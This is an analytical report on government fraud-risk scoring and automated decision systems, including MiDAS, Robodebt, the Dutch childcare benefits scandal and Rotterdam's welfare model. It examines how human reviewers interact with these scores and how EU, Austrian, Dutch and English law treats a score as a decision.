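There is very little evidence on licensing itself. The Boston study measured violations rather than decisions about permits. No published trial appears to test whether a score changes an official's decision on an application for a licence to drive a taxi, run a bar or practise a trade. The closest cases with much public documentation concern permission to enter a country or to marry. Information about them comes mostly from legal disputes and governments' own descriptions, which don't show how often the scores are wrong or how often officials depart from them.

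The Home Office used a "streaming" tool to rate British visa applications red, amber or green, though an official still decided each application. Privacy International recounts that in 2020 the department agreed, under threat of litigation, to withdraw the tool, which discriminated between nationalities. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, the charity that brought the challenge, said that people from a secret list of countries received higher risk ratings, faced more sceptical scrutiny and longer waits, and were more likely to be refused.

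A rating that only directs scrutiny can still create a difference in refusal rates. Suppose two countries, one rated red and one green, each send 1,000 applicants, 100 of them ineligible. Officials examine the red-rated country's applications closely, catch 80 of the ineligible applicants and wrongly refuse 5% of the other 900, for a total of 125 refusals. They look only briefly at the green-rated country's applications, catch 30 ineligible applicants and wrongly refuse 1% of the rest, for a total of 39. The refusal rates are 12.5% and 3.9%, although both countries had the same share of ineligible applicants. If the agency uses those rates to update the ratings, the red-rated country stays red. Campaigners warned of this kind of feedback loop in the British tool.

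Canada's immigration department, by contrast, uses a system that identifies routine visitor visa applications and automatically approves their eligibility, which covers matters such as whether the visitor is likely to leave on time. An officer then checks for other grounds to keep the person out, such as a criminal record. Officers assess all the remaining applications. The department began with applications from China and India in 2018, and in 2022 extended the system to all visitor visa applications made from outside Canada.

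The department says that the system never refuses an application or recommends refusal, and that it does not tell deciding officers which rules sorted a file, to avoid influencing their decisions. As with DWP's hidden ratings for benefit advances, officers may still be suspicious of the files that reach them because they know the system has already approved the easy cases. Applicants outside the routine group may also wait longer, and a visitor who misses a wedding or a funeral as a result has lost what they applied for, even if the visa eventually arrives.

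### Permission to marry

Under Britain's triage of suspected sham marriages, the person has more to prove. When a couple give notice of marriage, the registrar must refer them to the Home Office if one of them is a foreign national with limited or no immigration status. The fullest public account of what happens next is in the Upper Tribunal's *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024), a ruling on a legal charity's freedom of information request. A model trained in 2018–19 combines eight criteria to give each couple in England and Wales a "pass" or a "fail".

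A couple who pass can marry after the usual notice period of 28 days. If they fail, they must wait 70 days while officials investigate. Nobody has refused them permission at that point, but they may lose their venue, or one partner's visa may run out. The Home Office also writes to ask them to comply with the investigation. Couples who do not comply and have no reasonable excuse are unlikely to get permission to marry. A couple who miss the letter could therefore be refused permission even though no official has found their relationship to be false.

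The result may also influence how an official reads the file. Home Office guidance defines a fail as the presence of factors "raising a reasonable suspicion" that the relationship is not genuine, so the investigator starts with something close to a conclusion. One criterion is whether the registrar noticed unusual behaviour. An investigator who sees both the registrar's report and the failed result might treat them as two separate warnings, even though the result is partly based on the report.

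The only other criteria the Home Office has disclosed are the age difference between the partners and the number of journeys they have taken together. Shared journeys may suggest a real relationship, but a couple may have taken none because they are poor or one of them lacks a passport. If they knew this had counted against them, they could send other evidence, such as a joint tenancy. They can't respond in this way to the five criteria that remain secret.

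The department argued that disclosing those criteria would help criminal gangs coach couples. Two professors who gave evidence for the charity replied that people cannot easily change some facts about themselves, and that knowing a criterion does not reveal its weight. A lower tribunal sided with the department, while accepting that the process involved some indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. The Upper Tribunal upheld that decision in 2024, but it ruled only on disclosure and did not decide whether the model was accurate or whether officials investigated couples fairly.

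The Home Office may already have the records to compare its model with manual triage. According to guidance from December 2021, its staff triaged couples in Scotland and Northern Ireland by hand, using the same risk factors as the model. If the Home Office published how often each method led to an investigation, and how often investigators then found a sham marriage, outsiders could begin to judge whether the model was any better than the staff. Differences between the couples in each place would complicate the comparison, but the figures would still add to what is publicly known.

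## Inquiries and investigations into welfare fraud systems

Outsiders rarely see how a fraud flag turns into a refusal or a debt. The main exceptions are systems that harmed so many people that courts, auditors, parliaments or journalists obtained the records. Michigan's unemployment system and Australia's Robodebt scheme applied fixed rules, while the Dutch childcare benefits system and a welfare model in Rotterdam estimated risk. All four involved people in the process, but their chances of changing the result differed greatly.

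### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. Under state law, fraud requires both an overpayment and an intentional false statement or omission. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, MiDAS looked for both by comparing the weeks in which a person claimed benefits with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer didn't specify which weeks the wages were for, MiDAS spread them evenly over all 13 weeks of the quarter.

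Suppose a woman earns $3,900 in the first three weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other ten. Averaging her wages over all 13 weeks gives $300 a week, so she appears to have hidden earnings in every week she claimed.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. It asked whether she had intentionally given false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits, and offered eight answers to the second question. If she chose "I needed the money", or answered that someone else had filed or certified her claim, MiDAS classified the case as intentional fraud even if she had just denied it. It did the same if she failed to reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. MiDAS searched back six years, so some questionnaires went to people who had long since stopped claiming. Claimants who had chosen electronic contact got an email that asked them to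 check their account but did not mention fraud.

The penalty was four times the overpayment, or twice the overpayment if it was under $500, plus interest of 1% a month. The agency could take the money from tax refunds and wages. It demanded repayment of $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380 from Patti Jo Cahoo, who later sued. Gilman reports that the state's annual income from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million, and that people lost homes and job offers. She also reports that people were driven into bankruptcy, but puts the number at more than a thousand in one passage and over 11,000 in another.

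### Who decided in Michigan

Evidence in the case showed that staff could carry out every step except generating the questionnaire, but they applied the same rules as the computer when deciding whether someone had committed fraud. Many accounts nevertheless say that no human took part. Gilman repeats this from a 2019 appeal ruling, in which the court was summarising allegations it had to assume were true. The claimants later dropped the allegation that the agency had hardly used human review and argued instead that the review was cursory.

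Michelle Davison's case shows how little a human reviewer could add. An employee opened an investigation in October 2014, and MiDAS sent a questionnaire to an address where she had probably stopped living. In December she phoned the agency and gave the address of a homeless shelter, but nobody resent the questionnaire. In January an examiner found that she had committed fraud, and a manager approved the finding. Staff names appear beside every stage of her case but one. The rules required a fraud finding when a claimant did not reply, so the finding would have been the same if the computer had processed her case alone. She won on appeal in 2017.

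Officials' accounts of the system do not always match its log. An agency witness concluded that an examiner had made the fraud findings against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by Fast Enterprises LLC*, the last stages of her cases appear in the log as "batch", the label for automatic processing. Those stages took seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

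The state agency once estimated that about 14.8% of its fraud findings might have been automatic, but in its final review it classified 40,195 of 62,784 cases, or 64%, as resolved by a computer program. The gap probably reflects different definitions of an automatic decision, since a person could open a case and the computer could close it later the same day.

CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, advised the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too harsh. The firm suggested that MiDAS recommend a result and an examiner review it, with a manager's approval needed only if the examiner disagreed. In the incentive model, this adds work only when the examiner overrides the recommendation. Gilman adds that the agency laid off a third of its staff when it adopted MiDAS, including almost the entire fraud investigation unit.

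People inside the agency objected too. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran its policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* recounts that the director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, switched off automatic fraud findings around August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. Claimants had sued four months earlier. When the U.S. Department of Labor told her in September that an automated system could not make such findings, she replied that federal rules contained no such limit.

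### What Michigan's error rates measure

The best-known figure about MiDAS is that 93% of its accusations were wrong. It comes from a state review that found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the rate applied to cases the computer had decided automatically, so it is not the error rate for every fraud finding in the period.

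The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the fullest count, which covers people who had not appealed.

| How the agency first resolved the case | Fraud findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer flag, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

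The agency reversed about 70% of the findings overall. Investigators may have prevented some errors, since the findings they handled were reversed less often. But cases were not randomly assigned to investigators or the computer, and the reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a missing reply. Federal monitors had found that most of the intentional fraud cases they examined were automatic findings based on a missing reply, so this policy would have raised the reversal rate for the computer's findings in particular.

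The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed 47.5% of the first 14,454 cases it reviewed that had some staff involvement, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaged wages accounted for 72% of those reversals. Reversals for all other reasons amounted to only about 13% of the cases reviewed. Most of the errors in these cases therefore came from one bad input, which a person could pass on as easily as a computer.

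According to the Talent Investment Agency, most reversals involved people who had received benefits they were not due but had not intended fraud. Where the agency had averaged wages, it reversed the finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers would not. Some of those claimants may have hidden earnings. The agency still should not have punished them without evidence, but the 93% figure measures unsupported findings of fraud, and the share of people who had been paid correctly must have been lower.

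### What the Michigan claimants recovered

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The state also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

Lawsuits took longer. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it declared its findings void and returned the money. In his case, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held four to three that people could seek damages from the state for such violations of their constitutional rights. The case ended in a $20 million settlement.

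Cahoo's case achieved less. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled in 2023 that two agency supervisors were immune from the remaining claims. The evidence showed that the four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before the agency collected anything, and no earlier case had clearly established that this procedure was unlawful. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. Two contractors settled for a total of $180,000 in 2024.

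### A debt by default in Australia

Robodebt, which Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019, was a rule that calculated debts from mismatches between two sets of records, not a score that estimated how likely someone was to have committed fraud. It is relevant to fraud scores because the computer's answer stood unless the person who received the bill disproved it.

Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the department divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed, it automatically raised a debt. Michigan had also averaged income, but over a shorter period. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so someone who earned A$26,000 between July and December and nothing in the next six months would seem to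 have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Their truthful reports of no income from January to June would then look false. The yearly total was accurate, but it did not show when the person had earned the money, and their benefit depended on that timing.

The department had seldom relied on averaging before Robodebt, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. Under the scheme, an average was enough to establish a debt, and the burden of proof moved from the department to recipients, who had to show what they had earned in particular fortnights, perhaps years earlier.

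Keeping a person in the process would not have been enough to prevent Robodebt's errors, because a compliance officer who had only the yearly income total would have worked out the same wrong debt by hand. Human involvement is nevertheless a common lesson drawn from the scheme, and IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who sums up the official inquiry's message in similar words. Economic Justice Australia, an advocacy group, made a more useful proposal in an earlier inquiry, arguing that a data match should only ever start an investigation by a compliance officer (reproduced on the law blog barnoldlaw, 2022). The officer could then ask an employer for the fortnightly figures.

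The Robodebt scheme sent debt notices to 526,000 people. Some took out loans or used up retirement savings to pay. Mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving notices gave evidence, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

Robodebt has no equivalent of Michigan's case-by-case review, so no comparable error rate exists. In 2020 the Australian government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. That decision treated all of those debts as unsound without establishing how many of the recipients had in fact been overpaid.

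### The officials who objected to Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, published its report in July 2023 with 57 recommendations. It traced warnings back to the planning stage. In 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, expressed reservations that the proposal was going forward without testing (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). Other public servants told the commission anonymously that they had felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the public service.

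The legal warnings are better documented. In November 2014 the Department of Social Services, a separate ministry, received advice that the proposed averaging was not consistent with the law. LSJ reports that the commission found no evidence that this advice reached the Department of Human Services at the time. Human Services has less of an excuse than this suggests, because in January 2015 it told its own minister that the law might need to change, and Social Services explicitly raised the same problem with it in January and February.

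Later warnings came from outside. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous cases before the scheme ended. The government still kept raising debts based solely on averages until November 2019. The prime minister apologised in June 2020.

People who testify after a scheme collapses have a reason to say they had doubts, so dated briefings and legal advice are stronger evidence than their recollections. Both kinds of evidence point to a difficulty that the incentive model leaves out. An official who doubts one flag can override it, but when a computer raises debts without sending anyone the file, an official who doubts them has to challenge the whole scheme, often against the wishes of senior managers. An override rate would not have recorded this disagreement, because officials had no individual flags to override.

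### Flags without reasons in the Netherlands

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority, which paid childcare benefit, introduced an automated fraud-detection system that included a risk-classification model that learned from past cases. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* notes that the Dutch Data Protection Authority criticised the model for using variables such as income and whether a recipient was a Dutch national. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that an official had to review each high-risk application by hand but received no information about why it had scored highly.

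This made it hard for the official to correct the model. She could check whether the invoices were complete, but could not tell whether the score had risen because of an odd invoice or because the parent was not Dutch. If the reason was nationality, the flag was no evidence of dishonesty, but she had no way of knowing that she should disregard it. Dutch officials knew that someone had been flagged but not why, so they had less protection from a bad score than DWP's reviewers, who do not learn that a request was flagged.

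The official also worked in an institution that expected to find fraud. A parliamentary investigation, which Gilman quotes, criticised a "basic attitude of mistrust" that followed from assuming 80% of recipients were fraudsters. Before opening a file, an official who believed this would expect at least 80% of flags to be right, so she would see little reason to override one.

As many as 30,000 parents were accused of fraud and told to repay money, often thousands of euros. They had to prove their innocence but could not find out what evidence was missing from their applications, and challenges took a long time. Over 1,600 children from affected families went into foster care, though this total includes any who would have gone into care anyway. Officials withheld information about the system and misled parliament. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised victims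 up to €30,000 each. Many have waited a long time for the money.

Lighthouse Reports describes the model as one of several ways the authority selected parents, and says the extent of its role remains unclear. Gilman cites a finding that people of foreign descent were 3.52 times more likely to be identified for fraud, but that figure does not separate the model from the other methods. Switching the model off would not have been enough to protect parents, because someone selected by an anonymous tip would still have had to answer an accusation that nobody would explain.

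### Rotterdam's ranked list

Rotterdam's model is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists the model file and, by accident, the training data. From 2017 to 2021, the model scored the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring tenth became eligible for investigation, and the city investigated about 1,000 people a year. The city trained the model on 12,707 people it had already investigated, half of whom had broken the rules. The training data did not distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate fraud.

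Of the model's 315 inputs, 54 came from caseworkers' subjective assessments, which covered matters as personal as a client's appearance. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reports that the model reduced one comment field to a 1 if the caseworker had written anything and a 0 if not, so praise for a client's determination had the same effect as a complaint about laziness. Caseworkers were not told that their assessments affected the ranking, and the manual for these assessments did not mention their use in a fraud score.

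The journalists measured the effect of each characteristic by changing it and running the model again. They started with a typical 30-year-old man, who ranked at position 16,815. The investigation zone began at about 27,000. Changing the sex to female raised the position by 4,542. Having two children added 2,134, the end of a long relationship 3,267, and trouble paying bills 1,959. These changes put the resulting single mother at 28,717, inside the investigation zone, although none of these characteristics is evidence of breaking a rule.

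Being selected for investigation was itself harmful. Some investigations involved only bank statements or proof of address, but in others inspectors visited the home, where they reportedly searched laundry and counted toothbrushes. An official review upheld one mother's complaint that inspectors had asked intimate questions in front of her children. Small errors could lead to a reduced benefit, a large repayment or loss of the benefit. The score determined whom the city investigated for such errors, but it was not the de facto decision on anyone's benefit, because an official still made that decision after an investigation.

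The model was not much better than chance at choosing these people. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it 50% more accurate than random selection, and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who examined its performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". If random checks found a broken rule in 10% of cases (an illustrative figure), a 50% improvement would raise the rate to 15%. In a year with 1,000 investigations, the city would find 50 more violations than with random selection, and 850 people would go through an investigation that found nothing.

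Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that its reconstruction has limits. The journalists ran their tests on the training data, which did not represent all recipients. It contained 52 people under 27, when a proportionate sample would have had about 880, yet being young raised scores more than any other characteristic. The city also refused to release results by group. The tests therefore show that the model selected parents and people with poor Dutch more often, but not whether those groups broke the rules more often.

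Rotterdam could have measured what its risk score added, and for whom, by comparing the people chosen by score with those it continued to choose at random while the model was running. The city suspended the model in late 2021, after a critical external review and after its own tests found bias it could not remove. It deserves some credit for openness, since it was the only one of dozens of cities to hand over its code.

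An agency doesn't have to investigate everyone a fraud-risk system flags. In Denmark, a national unit passes flagged benefit cases to local authorities, and Copenhagen investigates only 13% of them, according to Lighthouse Reports. The city may be rejecting weak flags, or it may lack the staff to pursue more.

### What a reviewer would have needed

These systems failed in different ways, and adding a reviewer would not have helped equally in each.

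| What went wrong | Clearest example | What a reviewer would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| No human decided | Robodebt debts and MiDAS findings made overnight | Actual wages for the weeks in dispute |
| A human lacked information | Dutch childcare benefits | The reason for the flag |
| A human was under pressure | Michigan examiners | Freedom to reject the rule's result |
| Selection worked as suspicion | Rotterdam | A say before the investigation began |

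The cases overlap. Michigan's examiners also lacked reliable wage data, and Dutch officials also assumed that fraud was widespread. The evidence of pressure is the weakest of the four because it consists mostly of what managers and consultants wanted. An examiner who applied a binding rule may have considered the matter settled without feeling any pressure. Some evidence suggests that pressure reached people later in the process. Gilman cites a newspaper report that agency managers complained about administrative judges who criticised MiDAS, and that a senior official in the hearing system then pressured the judges.

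### Failures that leave records

Inquiries examine systems that have already gone wrong, so they can't show how often scoring leads to this kind of harm. If 100 agencies used fraud scores and four caused scandals, readers would learn very little about the other 96 from four excellent reports. The features the scandals share may also be common at the other agencies. Many agencies set short reply deadlines and use averages when they lack more accurate figures, and some may catch the resulting errors before anyone pays money they don't owe.

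Assuming that uninvestigated systems work well would be just as wrong. In Michigan, appeals resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7%. The other 62,784 were not appealed, and the agency reversed roughly 70% of them when it reviewed them. An agency that judged its system by the number of complaints would have missed nearly all of those errors. Many of the people affected did not know they had anything to complain about until their tax refund failed to arrive.

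Weak fraud controls also do damage. Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) describes an audit of the same unemployment agency during the pandemic. The audit found that the agency paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, including payments to people in prison. According to Bridge Michigan, auditors found that a previous director had removed fraud controls from MiDAS during that period. The system, which had earlier accused tens of thousands of people without good evidence, then let through claims that a basic check would have stopped.

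## When the law treats a score as a decision

Judges and regulators have had to rule on whether a computer or an official decided a case, because someone's rights depended on the answer. Their rulings are useful evidence because a judge hears both sides and has to give reasons. But judges rely on the facts the parties supply, and none of the rulings discussed here was based on a comparison of similar cases with different scores.

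In the European Union, the dispute is about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's highest court reads this right as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights.

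A benefit agency would normally need such a law. The regulation's preamble names fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as a purpose for which such a law may allow automated decisions. Article 22 therefore allows automatic refusals, but lawmakers must first authorise them and provide safeguards, such as the chance to have a person intervene.

The word "solely" seemed to offer an easy way around Article 22. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, recalls that companies commonly thought a human at the last step kept them outside it. European data protection authorities had rejected the crudest version of this idea in guidelines adopted in 2018, which treated a decision as fully automated if staff routinely applied the computer's result without any real influence on it. The EU's highest court did not interpret the article until December 2023.

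### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the estimates to lenders. A lender turned down a woman, identified in the case as OQ, after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in general terms. It kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

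*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, sets three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court held that "decision" was broad enough to include the calculation of a score. A computer produced the score, so the second condition was met. On the third, the court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It concluded that a score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

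The court thus applied the word "solely" to the making of the score, not to the refusal of the loan. Noguera points out that a bank employee made the final decision. Under the older understanding, this would have ended the case, but the court chose to examine the scoring, which happened before the employee acted.

One reason for this choice was to avoid a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA could have declined to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

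The judgment doesn't define "strongly". "Almost all cases" was a finding about German lenders, not a minimum, and the ruling doesn't indicate what would follow if staff overrode a third of the scores, as supervisors in Allegheny County once did with mandatory flags. Verfassungsblog notes that the same score could be a decision when one bank refuses everyone below a threshold, but only information when another bank weighs it against other evidence. Yet the scoring company has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know how its customers will use the score. The court also left it to the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

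A high refusal rate among flagged claims is also weak evidence that officials relied on the score, since accurate flags would lead to many refusals even if officials judged every file on its documents. To find that officials draw strongly on the score, a court would need to know how they treat similar claims that were not flagged, or at least what they read before refusing.

### Scoring and deciding in the same office

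The court's main argument in SCHUFA, that a score with a determining role is itself a decision, doesn't depend on how many organisations are involved. There is a reason to confine the judgment to scores that pass between organisations, though. The court tied its concern about a gap in legal protection to an arrangement involving a scoring company, a lender and a borrower. A benefit agency that scores its own claims holds both the model and the file, so it can't say that someone else has the information. But a claimant may still face a similar gap, because the agency could refuse to explain the score on the ground that an official made the decision.

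Some welfare systems resemble SCHUFA. In Denmark a national unit flags benefit cases and passes them to local authorities, and under an interpretation published on Verfassungsblog, the judgment covers scores that one public body makes for another. Whether a flag counts as a decision would still depend on how strongly the recipient draws on it. Copenhagen investigates few of the cases it receives, so it would be hard to argue that the city draws strongly on the flag alone.

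Austria's courts have dealt directly with a public body that scored people itself. The public employment service, AMS, built a system called AMAS to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work from facts such as age, sex, education, health, care duties and work history. It sorted them into high, medium and low prospects, and the middle group was to receive the most support. AMAS left out motivation, debts, addiction and housing. Advisers were to discuss the result with each jobseeker, record any disagreement and then decide. Like the Polish profiling system, AMAS allocated help and did not look for fraud.

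The data protection authority banned AMAS in August 2020, before AMS could make it compulsory nationwide the following January. One of its concerns was that advisers, whose consultations had become shorter, might routinely adopt the computer's value. In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban because AMS had written guidelines and trained its advisers to question the result. In the court's view, the system's lawfulness did not depend on whether advisers would still accept the result routinely.

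In *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court, overturned that ruling two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. It held that the advisers' final say did not keep AMAS outside Article 22, since the lender in SCHUFA also had the final say. Training and guidelines might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on the value, but they did not rule out that the value was decisive. The court sent the case back because the lower court had not established what other information advisers would use or how much weight it would carry.

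This is the clearest authority for applying SCHUFA inside a single public body. It also calls for the right evidence, because an official can consider several factors and still let the score determine the outcome.

In the second round, on 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again found AMAS lawful, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The court reasoned that advisers kept full authority and could use additional information to override the recommendation. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, describes the ruling as supporting continued use of the tool. However, VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that AMS had already deleted the system and its data in autumn 2020, at a loss of about €2.5 million, and would not revive it.

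AMAS never went into compulsory national use, so the judges could not examine years of ordinary decisions. The advisers' authority to override the system is weak evidence of what they would have done. Polish clerks could also override their system, and they changed fewer than 1 in 100 results. However, AMS had planned more than a formal power to override. *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a presentation by the German e-government network NEGZ, lists a compulsory conversation with the jobseeker, training against bias, an ombuds office and monitoring to detect routine acceptance of the computer's value. If the system had run for a year, that monitoring could have supplied the facts the higher court wanted.

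A ruling from June 2026 makes individual claims harder. A man had asked an Austrian credit agency to explain its score, which a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The data protection authority ordered the agency to answer, and a lower court dismissed the agency's appeal because such scores were generally a decisive factor for its customers. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) annulled that judgment because the lower court had not identified a particular decision about the man that the score had shaped, and the mere possibility of harm was not enough.

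A claimant who is refused a benefit can at least point to the refusal, but would then have to connect it to the score, and the agency holds the records that could show the connection. A regulator is better placed, as the Austrian authority showed when it examined how AMS intended to use AMAS and acted against the system before the national rollout had affected any jobseekers.

### Choosing whom to check

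Most fraud scores select people for a check rather than recommend a refusal. After SCHUFA, the Dutch government feared that even this might be unlawful. Its own lawyers advised in March 2024 that choosing someone for extra checks on the basis of a profile was probably an automated decision with significant effects. This caused alarm because, as Çapkurt (2025) explains in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, no sector of Dutch government had a specific law authorising such profiling, so all of it would have been illegal.

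Seven months later, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, took a more permissive view in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). It accepted that selecting someone is a "decision" under Article 22, then considered whether the selection significantly affects the person. Having to answer questions, send documents or wait longer for a tax assessment does not normally count as a significant effect, and neither does a greater chance of having a genuine mistake found. An unannounced home visit triggered only by the computer does count, as does a risk label that other agencies receive automatically or that leads to intrusive checks year after year.

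The advice works through the handling of tax returns. Suppose a rule picks out first-time home buyers because they often make mistakes.

- If the computer does not select a return, it issues the tax bill automatically. The bill has legal effects, but it rests on figures from the taxpayer, employer or bank and not on the profile. Dutch law allows public bodies to automate decisions of this kind.
- If the computer selects a return, an official examines it and checks whether the assumption behind the rule is true of this taxpayer. The resulting bill falls outside Article 22 because a person has intervened meaningfully.
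- Selection may also have effects apart from the bill. If the same taxpayer faces a full check every year because of an old flag, those effects can become significant even if each bill is correct.

Public bodies may therefore select people by profile without a special law if they meet five conditions. They must investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand, and keep checking for it afterwards. Consequences for the person may begin only after meaningful human involvement, and the selection must not automatically have other significant effects. The person must also be able to find out about the selection, at the latest when they receive the final decision, although the law can limit how much detail they get in order to protect fraud control.

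The condition on human involvement requires an official to understand how the selection rule works and how it influences the eventual decision. Staff in the childcare benefits scandal could not have met this standard, because they knew that a parent had a high score but not why. Rotterdam's home visits would also have been doubtful if a high rank was the only reason for them.

It is less clear how the advice would apply to reviews like those of Britain's DWP, which hides the risk rating from staff. An official who doesn't know that a claim was flagged can't test the assumption behind the flag, though she also avoids being swayed by it. An agency might satisfy both aims by having her record her view of the file before telling her why the claim was selected.

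Çapkurt finds parts of the advice hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 22 and argues that it neglects European human rights law. The government disputes the first point. In a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, it denied that the authority had read Article 22 less strictly than the Luxembourg court. But in a written answer, also published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), it acknowledged that the norms for automated risk selection were not yet settled. The advice is a regulator's interpretation, which a court could reject.

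The authority had also not investigated what agencies were doing. In August 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) urged the Dutch tax service to produce a plan by 1 December for testing its selection tools against these requirements. A December 2025 study of public bodies more widely was not reassuring. For *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) sent a questionnaire to 86 organisations, received 36 complete answers and held group discussions with 11 organisations.

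The organisations in the discussions generally described tools that the ban would not cover, though some were still working out which tools they had. Many said that selection did not change how staff treated a file. Drouen and colleagues did not check this in practice, and an official who knows why a file was selected may well read it with more suspicion. The researchers also found that the organisations had generally not considered discrimination explicitly when developing and managing the tools.

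### The SyRI judgment and privacy

A court can stop a fraud-scoring system without ruling on who made the decision. SyRI (System Risk Indication), a Dutch programme, linked records from many public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit, tax or employment fraud. A match with its risk model could produce a report that the person deserved investigation, which the authorities could keep for up to two years. Unlike the selection tools in the later advice, SyRI had its own legislation.

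In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that this legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim but found the intrusion disproportionate without better safeguards. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, and the court could not verify the state's claims about how the system worked. The law also did not require the state to tell people that SyRI had processed their data.

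The judges thought a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even though it had no legal effect of its own. They did not decide whether the report met the exact definition of an automated decision in Article 22, because their privacy ruling did not depend on the answer.

This supports Çapkurt's criticism of the later advice. An agency could have careful officials and stay outside Article 22, and still lose in court because it linked too much data or kept its method too secret. The ruling also shows that passing a specific law isn't enough if the law has weak safeguards. The court did not examine how investigators handled individual reports, so the ruling is little help in understanding default acceptance.

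### Discretion in the common law

English law and the systems derived from it have an older rule that officials must not let someone else decide for them. When Parliament gives an official a discretion, she may follow a policy but must not "fetter" the discretion by applying the policy so rigidly that she no longer considers individual cases. In the *British Oxygen* case of 1970, the House of Lords allowed a ministry to refuse grants for items costing less than £25, provided it stayed willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

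A licensing officer must also make the decision herself. In *Lavender*, another case from 1970, a minister refused permission to extract gravel because his policy was to follow the agriculture minister's objections. The High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made it. An officer who refuses every applicant with a red rating, without considering the evidence, is open to criticism both for turning the rating into a fixed rule and for surrendering her judgment to the people who designed it.

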